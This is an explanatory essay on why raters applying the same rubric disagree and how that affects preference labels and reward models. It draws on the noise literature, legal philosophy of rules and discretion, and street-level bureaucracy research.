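# How raters applying the same rubric reach different judgments, and what this does to labelled data

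## What does it mean for raters to apply one rubric differently?

A rubric is a set of written criteria that several people apply to items of the same kind, so that the result will not depend on who is judging. Examination boards write rubrics for grading essays, and AI companies write them for judging chatbot answers. Sentencing guidelines and benefit rules serve much the same purpose in courts and welfare offices. A person who applies a rubric is a rater (AI researchers usually say annotator or labeller), and the judgment they record about an item is a label, which can be a score, a category, or a choice between two answers.

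Raters who use the same rubric often give the same item different labels. In *Noise*, the best-known general book on the subject, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses and food inspectors who rate indistinguishable restaurants differently. They call all such unwanted variation noise. The word covers several different kinds of variation, which a small invented example can distinguish.

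Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to repair a broken boiler, and it produces three answers. Answer A explains the tenant's legal position. Answer B is a letter ready to send, with hardly any explanation. Answer C briefly explains the legal position and then lists the steps to take. Three raters score each answer for helpfulness, using a rubric where 1 means "does not help" and 5 means "fully meets the user's need".

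| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

None of these raters broke the rubric. It has no rule for how much explanation a letter needs or how far an answer can fall short before it drops from 4 to 3, so the raters had to decide those points themselves. Discretion is the room a rule leaves for the person applying it to choose between outcomes. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) carries the term over from law to AI, using "alignment discretion" to mean annotators' latitude in deciding which model output is better or safer.

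### Level, pattern and occasion

Raters 1 and 2 both rank C first, A second and B last, but rater 2 marks each item one point lower. This is a level difference, or a difference in severity. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework of *Noise* to labels for AI tests. It measures level differences from a grid like the one above, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. A rater's level is the mean of their row, and level noise is the standard deviation of those means, which is about 0.47 here.

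Raters 1 and 3 have the same mean, but they give no answer the same score, and the letter that rater 1 scores lowest is the one rater 3 scores highest. This is a pattern difference, meaning that the two rank the same items differently because they read or weigh the criteria differently. (Kejriwal and colleagues write that level noise is zero only when judges decide identically. This is wrong, because raters 1 and 3 have no level noise between them even though all their scores differ.) In their own summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate pattern differences with two judges. Judge A is tough in general but softer on certain offences. Judge B is lenient in general, but perhaps less lenient than Judge A when the victim was especially vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein add that pattern differences are in many cases the largest and least obvious part of noise.

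A rater can also disagree with his own earlier score. If rater 3 scores the same letter again next week and gives it a 3 this time, that is an occasion difference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers were looking specifically for large inconsistencies, so the case shows how much a rater's scores can vary but is little evidence of how often this happens.

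Repeated judgments are better evidence of how often raters are inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. Ten people is a small sample. The instructions also asked for overall preference without giving criteria, so the figures reflect how stable people's preferences are more than how consistently they apply a rubric. Still, the 32% inconsistency rate is not far from the one that *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites in its survey of research on annotator disagreement, where annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across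 four language tasks.

Knowing the criteria well may not make a rater consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the person who devised a seven-category scheme divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were much the same each time, but the labels agreed with the earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This illustrates the problem but does not measure it, because the study had only one rater, who worked from category names without definitions.

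Occasion differences also make a single round of scores harder to interpret. Subtracting each rater's mean from the grid leaves rater 3's liking for the letter, which may be a settled view or a passing mood. Kejriwal and colleagues note that this residual includes occasion noise, which is hard to separate from the rest. Separating them requires having the rater score the same item on two occasions.

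### Is all of it error?

Noise is defined as unwanted variation in judgments, and whether variation is unwanted depends on what the judgments are for. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak asked where noise reduction should not be the goal, and Kahneman replied that he was mainly concerned with organisations that want to decide with one voice. Nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Sibony and Sunstein concede that pattern noise reflects individuals' values, preferences and tastes, which people usually prize in one another.

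Barbara Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from genuine differences of opinion, from subjectivity, or from an item with more than one plausible answer, and she argued that discarding it loses information. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement indicates error depends on the task. If two people count how often the name Susan occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. Identifying sexist language requires them to draw on their own background and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect a spread of answers with no single true label.

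Helpfulness scores mix questions of fact, such as whether answer A gets the law right, with questions that may not be factual, such as whether a letter would serve the tenant better than an explanation.

### Four sources of disagreement

Sometimes raters disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which annotators disagreed about two chatbot responses. One of the prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself in the voice of a server, while the other imitated the server's command prompt and waited for input. Both readings of the prompt are reasonable, and a rater who has one in mind will think the other response didn't do what was asked.

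In other cases the item is clear but the criterion is vague. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable, so the three rate different qualities. Criteria can also be clear individually but conflict when applied together. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who complains of tiredness and poor concentration, and raters who hold three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. A rater who puts reducing anxiety first may prefer a reply that recommends rest, while one who puts referral first prefers a reply that sends the user to a doctor. The rubric doesn't rank the principles, so raters can't use it to settle the disagreement.

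Raters with a real difference in values or taste would still disagree after any amount of clarification. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses did what the user wanted, so the choice between them came down to which verse the rater enjoyed more. Raters' values matter for a prompt about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, where one response rejected the premise and the other listed some ways.

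Finally, raters make mistakes. They misread the instructions, click the wrong button, or lose concentration. An annotator in PRISM gave scores of 47 and 1 on different occasions to a response that merely repeated the user's prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the 47 came from careless reading. Raters can also fail to notice errors in the responses they judge. One response in the set that Zhang and colleagues examined recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for an unrelated problem in number theory, and a rater who does not know the mathematics may well miss the error.

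The line between a conflicting criterion and a difference in values is the hardest to draw. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that annotators weigh factual accuracy, conciseness and empathy differently, and count this as legitimate variation that developers ought to preserve. Buyl and colleagues see unexamined power in much the same behaviour. Both descriptions can be right. If the organisation had written "accuracy comes before brevity", some of the disagreement would presumably go away, so part of the question is whether the organisation is entitled to settle the matter and wants to. The answer affects what to do next. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that fitting models to individual users may be appropriate when annotators differ in values, but when they read the criterion differently, the question put to them needs repair.

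Xu and Jurgens group the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include ambiguous language, missing context and noisy input. Task factors include how the task is formulated, the guidelines, the rating scale and the interface. Annotator factors include identity, preferences and errors. The ambiguous database prompt is a data factor, and the undefined "helpful" is a task factor. Taste and slips are both annotator factors, but Xu and Jurgens distinguish them by whether the variation is systematic, in which case a model could learn it, or random. They concede that the categories sometimes cannot be separated. The same text can be ambiguous for one task but not for another, and recorded disagreement may mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

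The form a disagreement takes isn't enough to identify its cause, either. A slip will usually look like an occasion difference, because the rater would not repeat it. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean actionable produces a stable pattern difference, and will pass every test of self-consistency while measuring the wrong thing, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn. Severity may come from an undefined scale or from temperament. Xu and Jurgens cite research that links agreeableness and conscientiousness to lenient scoring. Rater 3's score of 5 for the letter could have come from any of the four sources. Perhaps the tenant's question didn't make clear whether he wanted to understand the law or just get the boiler fixed. Or perhaps rater 3 reads "helpful" as "ready to use", prefers brevity, or meant to click 3. Repeating the item would expose a misclick, and an interview with the rater might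 distinguish between the other explanations.

### From labels to a reward model

AI developers use labels of this kind to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. The usual training material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Raters may make the choice directly, or researchers may derive it from separate scores. Zhang and colleagues did the latter with HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers scored from 1 to 5, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. By that rule raters 1 and 2 both slightly prefer answer A to answer B. The level difference between them has dropped out, since rater 2's severity lowers both scores equally. Rater 3 significantly prefers B, so the pattern difference goes into the training data intact. (Some developers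 train on the raw scores instead, and then severity stays in as well.)

Training fits the reward model to these choices, most often through the Bradley-Terry model: P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B). The reward model gives the two answers scores r_A and r_B, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers then train the chatbot itself to produce answers that score highly while, as Buyl and colleagues describe, keeping it close to a reference model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a newer variant, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also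 uses, an evaluator (often another language model) scores each answer on explicit criteria, and a weighted sum of the scores becomes the reward. The standard formula has one score per answer and no term for the rater, so it has to combine the differing judgments of raters 1 and 3 into a single score.

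## Why does a written rule leave room for judgment?

Under the helpfulness rubric in the boiler example, each rater had to decide how much explanation a letter needs. The organisation could add a line on that point, and another when the next gap appears. Philosophers of law have long argued over whether such additions could ever close every gap, and much of their debate concerns an imaginary rule about a park.

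### Clear cases and borderline ones

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) supposes that a law forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly covers cars, but it is harder to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word can guide people only if it has some standard instances that nobody doubts, which he calls the core of its meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others. A bicycle, for instance, carries a person on wheels but has no engine. Such cases keep appearing because people keep inventing things.

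Logic can't settle borderline cases. To deduce that a rule against vehicles bars roller skates from the park, a judge needs the premise that roller skates are vehicles, which is the point in dispute. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the word covers the case and take responsibility for the decision. Hart thinks such a decision can still be sound or unsound, judged against some idea of what the law ought to be.

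Hart was also arguing against the American legal realists, who thought that rules settle very little. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart thought the realists overestimated how uncertain the law is from day to day because they had studied so many difficult appeals. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had conceded in 1930 that litigated cases resemble ordinary disputes about as much as sleeping sickness resembles normal life. Similarly, examining only the items that raters disputed shows why raters disagree, but not how often the rubric settles the label.

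In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. The chapter that introduces the term, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, begins with the point that law works over large areas of life because most people can recognise particular acts and things as instances of general classes. The phrase came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the vagueness a word might turn out to have in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that readers have underestimated the difference between the two uses. On its reading, Hart was mainly making a policy argument that officials ought to apply rules in a way that requires discretion, but readers took him to derive discretion from the nature of language.

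Hart argues in the book that rule-makers cannot foresee every case, and do not fully know their own aims until an unforeseen case makes them choose. Officials who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, or weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet. They could fix a definition in advance and apply it whatever happened, which would be predictable, but they would be deciding later cases without knowing what those cases involved. On this account, rules leave some cases to judgment because settling them early would be a mistake.

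### Purpose in clear cases

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that even the clear cases don't depend on the meaning of a word. He said people can easily apply the vehicle rule to a noisy car because keeping the car out serves any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or the safety of people out walking. He then asked whether the rule also keeps out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

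Fuller's other example is stronger. A law fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who is sitting upright and snoring at 3 a.m. after dozing off while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the law covers the passenger and not the man with the blanket. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law. Schauer prefers this example because a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, while the snoring passenger is asleep by almost anyone's definition.

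Schauer also uses the truck example against Fuller's conclusion. If veterans wanted to plant a memorial bed of poppies, nobody would think the vehicle rule prohibited it. The truck is a puzzle only because people know it is a vehicle before they ask what the rule is for. This seems right, and it means that a judge can know exactly what a rule covers and still have to choose whether to follow it when the result is silly. Legal systems differ in how much freedom they give judges to make that choice.

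Two raters may agree about what a line of a rubric means and still give different labels, because one follows the line and the other follows what she takes to be its aim. Telling both to follow the aim would not always bring them together, because they may disagree about what it is. For example, someone who thinks a ban on vehicles in a park is meant to keep it quiet will allow a bicycle, while someone who thinks the ban is for safety may not, though both would exclude a noisy car.

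### Weak and strong discretion

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished weak from strong discretion in "The Model of Rules" (1967). In his example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has weak discretion because he may need judgment to decide who they are, and he can get it wrong. (Dworkin also called it weak discretion when an official has the final say and nobody can overturn the decision.) If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order contains no standard for choosing. He can still choose stupidly or spitefully, but any five men would satisfy the order.

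Dworkin argued that principles still bind judges where the rules run out, so judges do not have the strong discretion that he read Hart as giving them in the penumbra. A rule fixes the result if it applies, while a principle counts in favour of a result but can be outweighed by another principle. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. Schauer points out that the majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the inheritance. The court still refused it to him, and Dworkin explained the decision by the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. That principle does not always prevail, since somebody who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may gain a right to cross it.

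If principles bind judges, a hard case may still have a right answer. Judges can disagree about how much each principle weighs, but this does not prove that the law contained no answer, because one of them may have weighed the principles badly. In *The Model of Principles*, Christie (1968) rejected both Dworkin's conclusion about discretion and the distinction between rules and principles on which it rests. Legal philosophers have argued about the issue since.

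Weak discretion is enough to explain why raters differ, whoever is right in that argument, because two sergeants with the same order and the same platoon could pick different men in good faith. But given Dworkin's objection, when raters split over whether an answer is helpful, an organisation can't tell from the split alone whether there is no right label or whether half of the raters missed it. A rubric that asks only which response a rater likes better is closer to "pick any five", so a split under that rubric is not a sign of error.

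### Rules, standards and what each costs

Whoever drafts a rubric still has some control over how much room it leaves for judgment. Scholars of law and economics call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts lead to which outcome, while a standard states an aim and leaves the decider to apply it. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) give a speed-limit example that they credit to Louis Kaplow (1992). A law can prohibit driving faster than 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or driving at excessive speed, which is a standard.

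The rule is harder to write, because the law-maker has to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous. It also penalises a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog. More research before drafting can reduce such errors, but that takes more effort. The standard is easy to write, but then every court has to decide what "excessive" means, and drivers can't be sure beforehand whether they are complying. It may not produce fewer errors, because the people applying it have biases. For example, a judge who knows that a journey ended in a crash may be more likely to call the speed excessive.

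In the classic analysis, rules work better for conduct that is frequent and similar, since the law-maker has to draft them only once, and standards work better for conduct that is rare and varied. Labelling chatbot answers has features of both. Raters make very many judgments, which favours rules, but users ask about widely different subjects, which favours standards. Rules are supposed to save courts time, but Laux and colleagues, who went on to compare rules and standards in an experiment with image annotators, suspect that labelling may be different. A detailed rule can give annotators more criteria to check for every image, while an annotator applying a standard may decide at a glance.

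An organisation can also combine standards that need interpretation with explicit directions. Laux and colleagues give Facebook as an example, based on what they call anecdotal evidence. Its public Community Standards require moderators to interpret whether an image glorifies violence, but it has also issued non-public Implementation Standards with explicit directions for graphic images, so its moderators have less discretion than the public document suggests.

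The contrast between rules and standards also weakens in use. Laux and colleagues cite Schauer's argument that people make standards more like rules, and rules more like standards, as they apply them. A police officer who ignores drivers doing 57 has loosened the limit of 55. In the other direction, Laux and colleagues suggest that an annotator told to flag violence may settle on a private rule that any picture of a bleeding person counts. Such a rule makes the annotator quicker and perhaps more self-consistent, but different annotators' rules need not match. If a colleague has settled on visible weapons instead, the two will disagree steadily and without doubt about pictures of surgery and hunting rifles.

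### Three situations that call for judgment

Vague terms are the most familiar source of discretion in a rubric. Suppose a rubric for answering a tenant's question about a broken boiler includes the line "Keep the answer short." Three sentences are clearly short and ten pages are clearly not, but raters could disagree about 300 words. The drafter could replace "short" with "under 200 words". Raters would then agree about length, but they would have to mark down a 210-word answer even if its extra sentence warned the tenant about carbon monoxide.

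Criteria can also conflict, as they did for the user who complained of tiredness. Even a single line of a rubric can contain a conflict, such as "Give steps the user can take today, and refer legal questions to a professional." Under that line, a rater could prefer an answer that explains how to write to the landlord and what to do if he ignores the letter, or one that sends the tenant to a housing lawyer. Buyl and colleagues compare the choice between such criteria to Dworkin's weighing of principles. They add that a label showing only which response the rater chose does not record why, so later readers cannot see how the rater balanced the criteria.

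Sometimes no criterion covers the difference between two answers. Suppose a rubric's only relevant line is "State the law correctly", and both answers do so, but one opens by sympathising with the tenant about the cold. A rater who must choose between them can't use the rubric to decide, and this is about as close as a rater comes to strong discretion.

Buyl and colleagues define the second and third situations exactly. For two responses to a prompt, each principle scores +1 if the first response follows it better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. If at least one principle scores +1 and another −1, the principles are in conflict. If all score 0, the result is indifference. Otherwise there is consensus, and a rater who picks against it is acting arbitrarily under the rubric. The scheme doesn't account for vague terms, because it assumes an oracle that can judge perfectly which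 response follows each principle better, and Buyl and colleagues admit that many principles are too vague for that.

The scheme also shows why adding lines to a rubric may not close the gaps. A new principle guides raters where the old ones favoured neither response, but it can also contradict the old ones, so Buyl and colleagues expect more consensus and probably more conflict too. Narrower principles conflict less but may leave more cases uncovered. Whether conflict or missing coverage matters more depends on how common each is in real preference data, which Buyl and colleagues also measured.

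### Does room for judgment make raters differ?

When a written rule leaves room for judgment, people can disagree about how to apply it, but they can also share an interpretation. Schauer gives an example from baseball. Before the American League and the National League began playing each other regularly, their umpires called strikes differently, although both groups claimed to be interpreting the same words in the same rule book. An American League umpire who used the National League's strike zone would have faced criticism or sanctions. So people could usually tell whether an umpire was following the rules, even though the rule book alone did not settle where the strike zone was.

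Training can make specialised vocabulary clear. "Bailment" and "replevin" mean little to most people, but Schauer notes that they can have plain meanings among lawyers. Likewise, a rubric term that looks vague to an outsider may be clear to raters who have spent months discussing examples of it. We therefore can't assume that raters will disagree because a rubric's wording is vague. Nor can we assume that the wording is clear because they agree, since they may be following a local convention, and a team elsewhere with the same rubric might agree just as firmly on something else.

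Conventions like the umpires' depend on people seeing one another's decisions and objecting when somebody departs from the practice. Courts have this through appeals and precedent, but Buyl and colleagues point out that the labelling of AI responses has no built-in equivalent. Developers have handled this in different ways. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that for one dataset it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, which can raise agreement even if the instructions stay the same.

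## How do front-line officials reach different decisions under the same rules?

A welfare clerk usually decides a claim with nobody watching except the claimant. The clerk is a street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over their benefits or punishments. Teachers, police officers and lower-court judges are too. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky outlined a theory of how such people work in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and expanded it into a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), to which he added a chapter in 2010. He argued that the habits these workers develop to cope with the job become, in effect, public policy, even if the legislature intended something quite different.

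### How routines become policy

Street-level workers typically have more cases than they can handle properly. Lipsky mentions legal-services lawyers who had 80 to 100 clients but were actively working for only a dozen or so, and a court that dealt with 72% of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more people brings little lasting relief, because demand for a free public service grows as the service expands. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until traffic was as slow as before. New York's 911 line attracted so many calls that the city ran a campaign asking people to use it less.

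The goals of the work also conflict. A welfare office has to support people's incomes and reduce their dependence on support, and a police force has to keep order as well as enforce the law. If nobody has ranked these goals, a worker can usually defend a decision by citing one of them. Managers find it hard to measure how good a decision was, and they can't sit in on every interview. Clients have little influence either, because they mostly can't get the service elsewhere.

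In the 1969 paper, Lipsky says workers cope through simplifications, which are mental categories that make a situation easier to understand, and routines, which are habitual ways of carrying out a task. Police officers breaking up a bar fight may have no time to find out who started it, so they arrest both people. They also tend to be lenient with suspects who seem sorry and harsh with those who seem disrespectful. If most officers in a city do this, it is how the city treats such cases in practice, regardless of its statutes.

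The available categories influence these routines too. In one year, Boston's schools assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for what was then called mental retardation and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, although Lipsky reports that the two conditions are about equally common. The schools had special classes for the first group but not the second, and he infers that this and staff preferences explain the gap. The labels were therefore a misleading measure of how common each condition was among Boston's children.

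Lipsky doubts that anyone could eliminate discretion from such jobs. Police work is too varied for a manual to cover, and people want judges and teachers to respond to individuals even though they also want everyone treated alike. He observes that reformers sometimes restrict workers' discretion and sometimes try to increase it.

### Why do colleagues differ?

In Lipsky's theory, shared rules and working conditions lead overworked officials to adopt similar shortcuts, but they don't explain why one clerk approves a claim that another turns down. He attributes such differences partly to workers' personal standards of who deserves help. A public housing manager, for example, may feel more sympathy for elderly applicants than for others who are equally eligible.

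In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to stop its staff from acting on such sympathies. To racially integrate its housing projects, it told them to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and to move anyone who refused these offers to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked assigning people to projects where they didn't want to live, and worried particularly about the elderly white applicants whom the agency had traditionally favoured. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and interpreted the exceptions generously for them. The office often lost files, so an employee could also help an applicant just by finding their file. Other applications went through the ordinary routine, and an applicant's chances presumably depended on who handled the file.

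Judgments also depend on a worker's other cases. Lipsky points out that a pupil who seems a fast learner in one school might seem slow in another, and that police may overlook an offence in one setting that they would treat as a crime elsewhere.

Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, who collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors, treat these judgments of people as central to the work. In *‘Playing the rules’* (2015), they describe the prevailing academic account as a "state-agent" narrative, in which front-line workers implement policy more or less faithfully and the problem is how to control them. The workers' own stories suggested what the two had earlier called a citizen-agent narrative, in which workers first decide what sort of person they are dealing with and what that person needs, and then see what they can do under the rules. A passage quoted on Administrative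 Law Matters, a public law blog, describes the resulting conflict between clients' needs and character, as workers define them, and the demands of rules, as workers understand them.

Workers can therefore disagree about the client as well as the rule. Two counsellors who agree on what every rule means may still disagree about whether a man who missed three appointments is struggling or not trying. Maynard-Moody and Musheno don't reject the state-agent account, because workers who exercise state power over others can't give up the responsibility that comes with it. They also argue that "playing the rules" can produce local inequities as well as local equities.

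Workers may also have different ideas of what the job is. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Zacka spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States, where staff had to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once. If a client starts to talk about a painful personal problem when the waiting room is full, listening is respectful but keeps everyone else waiting. Zacka argues that such choices wear people down, and that many respond by narrowing their idea of the job, often unconsciously, until they can live up to it. Of the three types Zacka names, the indifferent worker concentrates on processing cases, the enforcer on catching people who break the rules, and the caregiver on the needs of the client at the desk. If this is right, the same working conditions can make colleagues less alike, because the pressure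 to specialise doesn't determine what each of them specialises in.

*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers and colleagues, 2015) classifies how officials behave under pressure. They can move towards clients, for example by bending a rule to help them, away from clients by rationing or routinising the service, or against clients, for example by applying the rules rigidly. Chang and Brewer (2022) reviewed 214 articles in *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration* and ranked the 2015 paper the most influential in its research network after allowing for the articles' age.

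All three kinds of difference among raters can arise this way. An enforcer who is stricter than her colleagues with everyone shows a level difference, while a caregiver who is generous only to clients he finds sympathetic shows a pattern difference. Someone who listens on quiet mornings and cuts people short on busy afternoons shows an occasion difference. Fieldwork can suggest how each difference arises, but measuring the differences requires comparable cases.

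### When more rules mean more choices

Lipsky thought that a longer rule book could make supervision harder, because the regulations in most American welfare departments were very long and constantly changing. Staff could not follow all of them, so they enforced them selectively.

Ontario Works, an income assistance programme in Canada, had 938 pages of directives. In *The Space in the Rules*, Baker Collins (2015) studied how its case managers viewed their discretion and dealt with complex and contradictory directives. In an invented example, one directive says to stop payments to anyone who has not filed an income statement, and another says to prevent families from losing their homes. One case manager stops a late filer's payment, another accepts the late form so that the family can pay its rent, and each can cite a directive. Baker Collins argues that in a setting this restrictive, implementing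 policy rigidly and giving citizens access to services may work against each other. Her research shows that case managers still have choices under very detailed rules, but because she studied a single programme, it does not show whether a shorter manual would have left them more.

The programme's purposes could also conflict. In *Value Discretion in a People-Changing Environment*, Baker Collins (2016) describes case managers who took "the long view", working with recipients from assessment through crises to the programme's work requirements. Welfare reform gave them two goals, changing people and getting them into jobs, but she found that changing people was not the shortest route to a job. A case manager who cares most about lasting change may therefore treat a recipient differently from one who cares most about a quick placement.

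Administrative Law Matters recounts Jennifer Raso's finding that front-line officials in Ontario's heavily automated welfare system still exercised discretion, through "creative data entry and the judicious use of notes".

Workers can also use the details of a rule to get around its main purpose. American veterans' hospitals could treat only inpatients, except for care such as blood tests before an expected admission. Very few patients treated under this exception were ever admitted. After the hospital system began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's new outpatient programme took on 148 patients in five months while the number in the pre-admission category fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from that category to the new programme. Lipsky infers that doctors had already been using the exception to treat outpatients. A doctor who read the exception literally would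 have had to admit the same patients or turn them away.

A strict rule sometimes moves the choice to an earlier stage. New York State introduced mandatory sentences for drug dealers, which meant life imprisonment even for an addict on methadone who occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney Richard Kuh thought this too severe, so he charged such people with lesser offences that carried sentences he considered fair. The judge had no discretion over the sentence for dealing, but the outcome now depended on what the prosecutor thought the defendant deserved.

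### Managers, different jobs and the evidence

Lipsky tends to portray managers as trying to carry out official policy and front-line workers as resisting them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, Evans argues from a study of two teams in an English social services department that senior managers also have significant discretion. They allocate resources, interpret policies and set priorities, so they help create the shortages and confusion their staff cope with. Evans quotes an early critic, Hasenfeld, who wrote in 1981 that there was no evidence that practices in welfare departments and schools owed more to low-level discretion than to deliberate policy at the top. For example, a clerk who keeps interviews to ten minutes may be coping with the queue or following a manager's instructions.

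Lipsky had already conceded some of this in his 1980 book, where he accepted that senior officials determine benefit levels and eligibility categories. Evans notes that the chapter added in 2010 also says policies structure the options open to workers. The objection seems strongest for differences between offices, since their managers may have given different instructions. It is less useful for explaining why two people with the same manager disagree.

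Some critics also think that Lipsky's concept lumps together very different jobs. *Street-level bureaucrats discretion and compliance in policy implementation* (2020) emphasises that the extent of discretion varies between settings and that public services differ in their concerns and ethical commitments. Lipsky expected readers to think of exceptions. He compared his concept to "professionalism", which helps people see how doctors differ from nurses, and said that his analysis applied less where the working conditions he described were absent. For example, officers on traffic duty have little discretion, and lawyers with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from overloaded ones. But Peter Hupe points out that we learn little about how much freedom of judgment a particular policy leaves by assuming that discretion is inherent in carrying out policy.

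Much of the evidence comes from interviews and case studies. In the articles that Chang and Brewer reviewed, qualitative techniques made up 40.1% of the analytical methods they counted, and interviews made up 31.3% of the data collection methods. 42% of the country cases or samples came from the United States. Qualitative research can uncover problems that a survey might miss, such as the lost files in Boston. However, officials usually talk about different clients, so it is hard to know whether a colleague would have decided the same case differently. Experiments can give everyone the same case, but they were the least common method in the review, at 4.5%.

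### How far does this apply to data annotators?

Like front-line officials, data annotators work quickly through many cases under guidelines somebody else wrote, and they develop shortcuts. One is the private rule that any bleeding person counts as violence, which is similar to a police officer's habit of judging suspects by their manner.

Some of what Lipsky says about alienation may fit annotators better than officials. He argues that officials work on only parts of their product and don't control its outcome, the raw material or the pace. An annotator labels one item among thousands, usually can't choose the items, and may never find out what happened to the model trained on the labels. Officials at least meet a variety of people, which Lipsky says is the most rewarding part of an often unrewarding job for police officers.

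Annotators rarely meet the people their decisions affect. A clerk may have to refuse a claimant in person, but an annotator who marks down an answer about a broken boiler will never see the tenant. This removes much of the emotional pressure that Zacka describes, and the physical danger that makes police officers watch for disrespect. Annotators can still be severe or lenient and interpret "helpful" differently, but sympathy for a particular person should matter less.

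An annotation firm also has much more control over its workers. Lipsky's officials could resist their managers partly because unions and civil service rules protected them, and partly because managers depended on them and could not intervene much in how they worked. A firm has a record of every label, so it can compare each one with a colleague's label or a known answer and drop an annotator who disagrees too often.

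Fieldwork in annotation firms suggests that people above the annotators do much of the interpreting. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), they report that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly influenced how annotators interpreted images. The categories came from above, and people at the firms largely took them for granted. Earlier research, they note, had largely blamed biased labels on annotators' subjectivity.

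Miceli and Julian Posada then studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The instructions reflected the clients' worldview, and workers who depended on the income tended to follow the instructions. Interfaces and performance metrics further limited the workers' choices.

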